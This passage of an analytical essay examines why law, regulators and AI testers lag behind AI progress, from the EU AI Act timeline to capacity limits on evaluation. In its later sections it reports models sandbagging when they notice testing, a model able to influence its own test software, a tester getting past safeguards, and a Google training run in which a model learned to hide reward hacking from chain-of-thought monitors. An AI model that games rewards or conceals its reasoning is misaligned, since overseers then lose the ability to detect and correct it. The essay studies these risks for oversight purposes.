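| Recombinant DNA | Containment in laboratories | Scientists' own warnings | 4 years |

The dates in the last column depend on the starting point chosen, as with any measure of lag, but they show that preparation need not be slow. Recombinant DNA went from first experiment to official guidelines in about the time the US Navy took to accept a better way of aiming its guns.

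Berg and his colleagues had unusual advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, a few public bodies paid for most of it, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Berg wrote in 2008 that it is too late for this approach once company scientists dominate a field. Companies dominate the development of advanced AI, and they compete for customers and investors. The guidelines also bound only those who took public money, and the meeting deliberately left out biological weapons and most ethical questions.

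It is also hard to say what the precautions achieved. The feared epidemic never happened, and further research suggested that most of the experiments were much safer than the scientists at Asilomar had assumed. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the guidelines in 1978. No one could have known in 1974 how safe the experiments were, which is one answer to a critic who says that the pause delayed useful work to prevent an imaginary danger. Another is that relaxing a rule that proves too strict is far easier than recalling a bacterium that has spread.

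Competition can also change routines without an accident, though it may take even longer. Mukherjee, in *There's Always a Time Lag (With a Price Tag)*, writes that American engineers developed statistical quality control in the 1920s, and that Japanese manufacturers took it up after the Second World War and built new production methods around it. American companies struggled to respond in the early 1980s, about half a century after the original invention, because they lacked the teams and delegated authority that the new methods required. Mukherjee blames this lag for a rise in unemployment and bankruptcies, which surely overstates its effect, since a deep recession hit the United States in the same years.

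### When a first accident cannot be undone

Learning from accidents works only if enough remains afterwards to apply the lesson. The Western Railroad lost two trains and kept running, and the steamboat trade survived hundreds of explosions. Some technologies could cause an accident that allows no recovery, such as the release of an engineered disease or, as some AI researchers fear, of an AI system that people can no longer control.

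A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of accidents an institution needs before it acts. If a share q of accidents is irreversible, and each accident is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n of them without an irreversible one is

(1 − q)^n

Suppose that one accident in a hundred is irreversible. An institution that acts after its first accident, as the Western did, has a 99% chance of avoiding an irreversible one before it acts. An institution that needs 20 accidents has an 82% chance, and one that needs 233, the number of explosions counted by 1848, has about a 10% chance. One in a hundred is only an assumption, but at any given rate, learning slowly is much more dangerous than learning quickly.

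The calculation also assumes that the risk, q, stays the same from one accident to the next. Small accidents usually outnumber large ones and tend to come earlier, which gives institutions some warning. A rule about boiler pressure stayed useful for decades because boilers changed slowly. If AI becomes more capable between accidents, q may rise with each one, and the lesson of a small failure may not apply to the next system.

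When the first serious accident might leave no chance to learn from it, people have to learn from something else, such as near misses. The American nuclear industry shows how easily organisations fail to learn from them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built the reactor urged it to send new instructions to the owners of similar plants, but the company did not send them in time. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

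Congress required licences for civilian nuclear reactors in 1954, before the United States had a commercial one. But regulators concentrated on large breaks in pipes and gave less attention to small faults that operators might misunderstand. Within nine months of the accident at Three Mile Island, the industry founded an institute to collect reports of faults and pass them on to every plant. Its members had a strong reason to take part, since another accident anywhere could have closed all their reactors.

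Deliberate testing is the other substitute for accidents. The Franklin Institute could burst boilers in a yard, without endangering passengers, instead of waiting for another steamboat to explode. Testing AI models before release follows the same principle. Tests help only if their conditions resemble real use, which the Bureau of Ordnance failed to ensure when it tested a naval gun on dry land.

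## Why law and regulation move slowly

People can learn from tests before an accident happens, but someone still has to turn the results into binding rules. Congress took 16 years to do this after the Franklin Institute's boiler tests. Several generations of AI models can appear while rules are being made.

### The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and two colleagues popularised the term "pacing problem" in their 2011 book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant argued that law changes more slowly than technology because many laws are based on assumptions about the technology of their day, and because legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower.

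Faster lawmaking would not remove the dilemma that Amodei cites, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but its harm becomes clear only once factories, jobs and habits depend on it. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the motor car's worst effect was the dust it raised from untarred roads. A parliament able to legislate in a week would still have regulated the dust, because the car's more serious harms were not yet clear.

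The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to write at the request of governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. If policymakers act on thin evidence, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, they leave people exposed in the meantime. Developers also hold much of the evidence. They know which safety problems came up in training, and they use more capable models internally than the ones they sell. How soon a government notices a new risk therefore depends partly on what companies tell it.

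AI can also change in ways that legislators did not allow for when they negotiated a law. Bengio and colleagues cite rules that depend on the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that gave better answers by computing for longer before it replied. The threshold counts only the computing used in training, so it misses this kind of improvement.

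### Six and a half years of the EU AI Act

Before a rule can affect anyone's behaviour, officials have to notice a problem, agree to act and draft a text. Often somebody then has to write technical standards, and an authority has to hire people to enforce the rule. The EU's AI Act, the first broad AI law in any large economy, has met delays at every stage.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
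| December 2022 | National governments agree on their position, a week after ChatGPT's release |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
| December 2023 | Governments and Parliament reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
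| 2 December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems in products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by its use. Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan counted as high-risk, and its makers would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. This scheme did not suit general-purpose models, because the same model can rank applicants and write software. Governments had started to add wording on such systems before ChatGPT appeared, but Parliament proposed detailed duties for the underlying models only in 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for them. The rules that matter most to frontier developers were therefore added late, although they took effect a year before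 the original date for the rules on high-risk systems.

The EU AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. Legal checks, translation and formal votes took up almost eight of those months, after the political deal had been reached.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but leaves European standards bodies to work out how a company can demonstrate this. In 2023 the Commission asked them to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the law. Without the standards, they have to interpret the law themselves and hope that a regulator agrees. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the postponement was partly meant to allow standards and guidelines to be ready first.

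The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the duties would have applied (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Until that summer, a company selling recruitment software could not be sure whether it had weeks or well over a year to prepare.

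The new date for stand-alone systems is about 79 months after the proposal. Legislators took 39 months to make the law and gave companies and authorities 24 to prepare. Only the last 16 months, the postponement, were unplanned. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold during the postponement alone.

Late standards were only one motive for the amendment. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the EU), national governments present it as part of a drive to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. Some of those who voted for it may have wanted lighter rules even if the standards had been ready. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards were available, or by a final deadline at the latest, but the legislators chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around these, though the standards could be late again.

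The same amendment also shows that the EU can legislate quickly. Around the beginning of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, created sexualised images of real people without their consent. In June, the EU adopted a ban on AI systems that make such images, and it applies from December. The ban was easy to agree on because hardly anyone defended the practice, and it did not require years of work on how to measure accuracy. Since the EU could add this ban within six months, its procedures alone cannot explain why the rest of the Act took years. Most of that time went into settling disagreements and working out technical details.

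Enforcement is the last stage, and may matter most. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists. They broadly agreed that whether AI law stays useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical wording. The survey invited 203 people, and few who replied worked in industry, so companies might see this differently. The Commission's AI Office received its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a date the amendment did not change, according to ComplexDiscovery. By then, developers of general-purpose models had been under legal duties for a year without facing fines from the office. The office also needs staff who can examine the models, and they are hard to hire.

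### Faster laws in American states

American states have moved faster, with narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 took only a year, but it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Wiener had introduced in February 2024 and Newsom had vetoed, so the whole effort took 23 months.

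New York's RAISE Act took about as long. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after its introduction. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits, its most demanding part, don't start until 2028.

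These states saved time by skipping the stage that delayed the EU, which was negotiating a common technical standard. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. The drawback is that companies largely decide how demanding their frameworks are. The three laws also apply to only a few large companies, whereas the EU's high-risk rules apply to thousands of employers, banks, schools and manufacturers.

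The federal government may still undo some state AI laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones that the government might challenge. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* advised companies to monitor those challenges while preparing to comply with the state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a company that expects a court or Congress to override the law has less reason to spend money on complying early.

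### Two models withdrawn within hours

In 2026, the federal government took only about two months to coordinate a response to the announcement of Mythos Preview without a new law, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. The response was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the government asked developers to let it examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The review was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define which models it covered, and gave officials until 1 August to do so.

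On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, essentially a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

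An American agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more. Under export law, however, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It could act within hours in 2026 because Congress had already been through the slow process of passing the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, with other technologies in mind.

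The old law fitted the new case badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter covered every foreign national but relied on a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China. It is also doubtful whether a user who gets an answer from a model has received an export. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but the user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In 2016 the department said that potential access alone does not count as a release. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the same rules don't treat the release of compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

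Outsiders also could not judge whether the order was fair, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government disclosed no specific threat. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting.

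The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. The company Legion Legaltech had challenged it in court on 23 June, but an order that short can easily end before a judge rules on whether it was lawful.

Its influence lasted longer. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a general release only in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, a voluntary scheme is voluntary in name only. The centre is close to the Democrats and harshly critical of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation,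 a think tank on the right, takes the same view of the scheme. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing without a statute, but courts can block only what someone challenges, and OpenAI complied.

Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare that October, reported that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers that do not know the criteria cannot prepare to meet them or tell whether officials apply them equally to rivals. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, fears that a president could favour companies in which his family has invested.

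None of this proves the order was wrong. If Sacks described the danger correctly, a year of public comment would have left a serious hacking tool on sale. Even Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same. But the department saved time by skipping the steps in which an agency must define what it is regulating, give its reasons and hear objections. Those steps cause much of the delay in ordinary rule-making, but they also let a company learn what the rule is and contest it.

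### Does law always lag?

Some existing laws apply to a new technology as soon as it appears. Bengio and colleagues note that tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, already applies to AI companies, as do criminal law and contract law. A person who uses a cloned voice to trick someone out of money commits fraud, even if no law mentions voice cloning. Executive Order 14409 directed prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted cybercrime under three existing statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, the oldest of which dates from 1952.

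Even when existing law covers a dispute and no new legislation is needed, courts can take years to decide how it applies. In May 2020, the publisher Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence for copying its legal summaries to train a competing search tool. ROSS closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit. It was not until February 2025 that a judge held that the copying was not fair use, the exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. An appeals court reached the same conclusion in September 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

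Old law can also apply to a new problem promptly but poorly. The law of negligence applied to the first factory accidents, but Ogburn complained that it left injured workers without compensation. Liability for AI could have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues point out that harm is often hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may be divided among the company that trained the model, the one that built a product on it, and the user.

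The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that people use the idea of law falling behind to describe several different problems. Sometimes society needs a new rule. In other cases it is unclear how an existing rule applies, the rule covers too much or too little, or the reason for it has disappeared. These problems need different remedies. For example, courts or regulators can decide whether access to a model counts as an export without waiting for Congress, but they cannot create a system of yearly audits by interpreting an old statute.

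Some delay is also deliberate. The EU originally allowed 24 months before its high-risk duties applied so that companies and authorities could prepare, and counting that time as a failure to keep up would be misleading. The same is true of time for public comment, if officials change the rule in response.

People who speak of a pacing problem face the same objection as Ogburn, that technology does not set its own course. Meg Leta Jones, an American scholar of technology law, raised it in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018). The events of June 2026 give her some support, since one letter removed two of the world's most capable models and a request changed the launch of a third. Governments also decide how far behind they are. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety that included a requirement for developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the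 government. Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in his own order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's. For more than 16 months, part of the American lag came from a decision to drop existing measures, which a faster legislature would not have prevented.

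## Whether the people who test and oversee AI can keep up

A government can restrict dangerous models only if someone can identify them. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU's AI Office do much of this work in the West. All three public bodies are small compared with the companies whose models they examine.

### Staff, money and models

The table gives approximate figures for 2025, except that the EU's budget is the sum with which the office started in 2024.

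| | Funding | Staff | Pay for specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | Up to £145,000 |
| US CAISI | $10 million a year | Perhaps a few dozen | Up to $195,200, the usual federal ceiling |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | More than 125, across all its tasks | EU scales for officials and contract staff |

The British institute tested more than 30 models in the two years to December 2025. The EU has a similar number to oversee. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the AI Act's computing threshold by mid-2025, and about two new ones had appeared each month during 2024. Only one of the AI Office's units specialises in the safety of such models, and in 2025 the Commission offered outside contractors about €9 million for technical help.

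AI developers often pay experienced researchers several times the British maximum. Public bodies also hire slowly. The US federal government took an average of 101 days to fill a post in 2023. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by nearly 80% in 101 days. The AI Office advertised for a lead scientific adviser at the end of 2024 and had not filled the post by the middle of 2025.

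But the number of staff may matter less than the time an assessment takes. METR's study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and involved about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, so a hundred specialists could do well over a hundred such studies a year, far more than there are frontier developers. This study dealt with only one question, though, and a full examination would also cover biological weapons, hacking and much else. Adding staff would also do little to shorten the wait for interviews and internal data. In eleven weeks, at the same rate of doubling, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by more than half.

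The findings can therefore be out of date when they appear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, which is about one doubling time.

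Private testers are few as well, and developers share them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists tests of four models from three developers and a longer report on a fifth model, from OpenAI. Sharing testers gives more developers access to scarce expertise, but it also means that one tester's mistake can affect several developers. In late July 2026, the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular traced all the breaches to one issue. The companies disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last.

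### How Britain built a testing team in 2023

The British institute shows that a government can build such a team quickly. In April 2023, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. When he started, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. By early September, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce had recruited academics such as Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge, and formed partnerships with outside testing groups, including the one that became METR. In November it became a permanent institute.

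Hogarth had advantages that most officials lack. He had funding before he had staff, and he reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The government added a special allowance to ordinary civil service salaries that could more than double them at senior levels. Sunak was also due to host an international summit on AI safety at the start of November, which gave everybody a deadline. The taskforce needed no new law because it had no power to compel anyone.

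Britain's AI Safety Institute took months to recruit its first experts and more than a year to get them regular access to new models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised early access to their models in June 2023, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the institute test models before release. By the end of that year, the institute was testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI together with its American counterpart.

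### How developers test a model before release

Most testing takes place inside the companies, and there is a lot to test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and the possibility that people lose control of the model.

In each area, a developer first works out how the model could do serious harm, either by itself or in the hands of somebody misusing it, and sets a level of capability at which this becomes realistic. Many developers have promised particular precautions once a model reaches that level. Testers then try to get the best performance they can from the model by giving it tools, good instructions and many attempts, because a lazy test would make a dangerous model look harmless. They also check whether the model recognises that it is being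 tested and underperforms on purpose. Other staff try to get around the safeguards, and outside testers repeat some of the work.

Some safety tests run overnight on a computer, but others take experts weeks. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some now had only days with a new model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

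Both could be right. An automated test may find in an hour what took a person a week in 2023, so a shorter testing period does not necessarily mean that testing got worse. But automation helps least with the unexpected abilities that this tester described, because someone has to suspect a danger before writing a test for it.

Better safeguards can also slow testing. The British institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for a model released six months later.

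Outsiders can judge the tests only if the company describes them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that sets out a model's abilities and safety results. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised this kind of transparency under a G7 code and at a summit in Seoul. Google said it had tested the model before release. The card appeared about three weeks later, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called it meagre. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

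A company that hasn't finished testing a model can act as if the model is dangerous. Google found in 2025 that its Deep Think model might have reached an early warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. According to The Decoder, the company was still evaluating the risk but had already put precautions in place. This approach is easier for a company to accept when the precautions are a small burden than when they require it to withhold a product.

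### Why tests wear out

A test stops being useful when models get nearly everything right. METR's curve for the time horizon shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a test has 100 tasks that each take a person four hours, b in the formula is 0.8, and the horizon doubles every four months.

| | Model's time horizon | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 hours | 50 |
| After one year | 32 hours | 84 |
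| After two years | 256 hours | 97 |
| After three years | 2,048 hours | 99 |

In the third year the score rises by only two or three tasks, a difference that could easily be luck. The test stops being useful after about two years, and sooner for checking whether a model has crossed a high threshold.

Testers can write longer tasks, but timing people on them takes more work. Timing people on 100 tasks of 40 hours each takes 4,000 hours of skilled work, or more than two years for one person. For tasks of 320 hours, it takes about 18 years. Unless testers rely on estimates or use fewer tasks, the hours needed double each time the horizon does.

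Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to its system card (another name for a model card), the model solved practically all of a standard set of hacking challenges, and most of the automated tests of its research ability could no longer rule out a dangerous level. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. Their opinion is useful because they work with the model every day, but a survey of 16 employees of the company that wants to release the model is a poor substitute for a test that anyone can repeat.

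The same system card describes two further difficulties. Under time pressure, staff used the model to repair the software used to test it, and Anthropic acknowledged that a badly behaved model could use this to influence its own results. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, received a version of the model less than two weeks before release. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without many more experiments and gave no formal verdict.

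Improvements in AI can also make experiments with people unreliable, as happened with METR's study of how much AI speeds up developers. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. By early 2026, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The remaining tasks were those on which AI helped least, so the results probably understated its effect.

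Other tests come too late. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions from overseers. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not exist yet.

### What human review means when AI writes the code

The people who run these tests also have to oversee how their company builds its models, and AI now does much of that work. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's securities filing (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

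Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a paper from June 2026, had earlier put the increase at only eight times for the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A rise from eight to 45 times within one quarter is so steep that the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Even the lower figure changes how code can be reviewed. If a colleague needed half an hour in 2024 to check what an engineer wrote in a day, eight times as much code would take four hours, and 45 times as much would take 22 and a half.

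Some engineers reached such volumes earlier. In January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that he had submitted 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next, all written entirely by Claude (Fortune, 2026). If he had spent eight hours just reading the 27, he would have had less than 18 minutes for each. He is not a typical programmer, but by the third quarter Anthropic's average had risen a long way towards his level.

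Most of this code does not turn into progress. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. METR's best estimate is that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. So the amount to review has grown far more than the progress it brings, which fits the earlier finding that gains shrink at each stage of software development. This makes oversight harder, because overseers have to deal with all the code, including the part that does not contribute to progress.

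AI also decides more of what to do. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so one AI system rates how much another has done, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic also reports, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, how well it can oversee and stop the actions of its AI agents. This matters more for safety, because a company could safely let AI lead half its research if it noticed and stopped every serious mistake, but could get into trouble at 5% if it did not.

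By contrast, Google's October safety report found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, and said that people remained involved in the parts that AI had begun to automate. Yet *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. Without a common measure, outsiders cannot tell whether much changed in those seven weeks or the two statements used different standards.

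If people can't read everything, they can read a sample. Suppose that they carefully check a share f of all changes, chosen at random, and always recognise a fault when they see it. If the same kind of fault occurs in k changes, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Reviewers who check a tenth of the changes have an 88% chance of noticing a fault that occurs 20 times, but only a 10% chance of noticing one that occurs once. Sampling is therefore a good way to find habitual mistakes but not rare ones. Reviewers can improve their odds by concentrating on the code where a single mistake does the most damage, such as the code that sets a model's rewards in training.

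### A misplaced penalty at Google

Google described a mistake of this kind in October 2026. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of cheating. A common form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by writing code that passes the checks but does not solve the problem. Developers try to discourage this with penalties in training. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

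The model could now avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. According to Google's safety report, which Cheng quotes, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

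These figures are worse taken together. If we take the 26% as the increase in cheating, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent cases rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

The run was small and did not produce any model that Google sells, so the figures cannot show how big the effect would be in a large run. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

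Researchers had known about this danger for more than a year, and Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake got through anyway, much as Knight Capital's old trading function did despite the company's written policies. Such a policy needs a routine check that the training software follows it, repeated whenever someone changes the software. As AI writes more of that software, there are more changes to check. Google deserves credit for publishing the case, since other developers can now look for the same fault.

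### Arnold's doubts about stopping in time

In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, argues that such failures of organisation could ruin even a technically sound safety plan. Arnold examines a plan that several AI developers favoured in some form. They would use weak AI to learn how to align stronger AI (make it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend), then make AI more powerful step by step, pausing if the next step looked too dangerous. Arnold grants for the sake of argument that the techniques work, and asks whether a company would really pause.

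He sees several reasons why it might not. Careful work is annoying, and employees who don't believe in the danger will find ways around the rules, especially if they have met pointless rules before. The signs that it is time to stop may be subtle, and people don't like to notice something that would wreck a major plan. During a pause, employees whose managers have no other work for them may carry on with the dangerous research unsupervised, or fear for their jobs and press for an early restart. The best researchers can also leave and continue the work at a company with fewer scruples.

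Arnold concludes that leaders of AI companies have to make this kind of organisational readiness one of their top three priorities. His impression is that they rank it somewhere in the top seven. He admits he cannot prove his conclusion and relies on ten years of trying to change how groups work. His outside evidence is also thin. He cites a hospital group in Iowa that took eight years to reduce its serious safety failures, though he is not sure he believes its figures. A former laboratory worker also told him that staff in biological laboratories tend to do as little for safety as they can get away with.

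Arnold uses nuclear plants and aircraft carriers as models of reliability, but they repeat much the same operation every day, while a frontier AI developer builds something new each time. Chip design may be a closer comparison, because an undetected fault in a new chip can be very expensive. Chip companies often have a separate team for finding faults that is larger than the design team, and senior managers review its evidence before production starts. This suggests that a company can learn to stop when its testers find problems if mistakes are expensive for the company itself, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company.

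Some later events have supported Arnold. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. The dispute showed that staff can overturn a decision by the people formally in charge, although it was not about a pause. OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained as he resigned that safety had taken second place to products.

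Anthropic's measures in late 2026 are the best evidence on the other side. Constantin reports that the company first moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards. At the end of November, it was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders in that work. It postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back general releases until it had better filters against misuse. It also introduced a short waiting period before new models may help build their successors.

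This addresses several of Arnold's worries. The people who would otherwise sit idle during the delay have other work, and the leaders who might have resisted the delay now share responsibility for its purpose. Amodei says no accident forced the decision. The move is also large by public-sector standards, involving about as many people as the British institute's entire technical staff in 2025.

It is less clear how much the move will achieve. People who are good at making models more capable still have to learn how to make them safe, and six weeks is a short time to learn that. A few weeks earlier, Cheng had noticed that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety priorities contained no goal for alignment, so the new arrivals may first have to work out what to aim for. Managers can also easily move them back.

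Anthropic has also not yet faced the hardest case, a pause with no known end. Staff can accept a six-week delay without changing their view of the company or their own future in it. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, but he also calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The longer a pause lasts, the more the company loses and the more attractive a rival's job offer becomes.

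## Whether the lag is a danger or a protection

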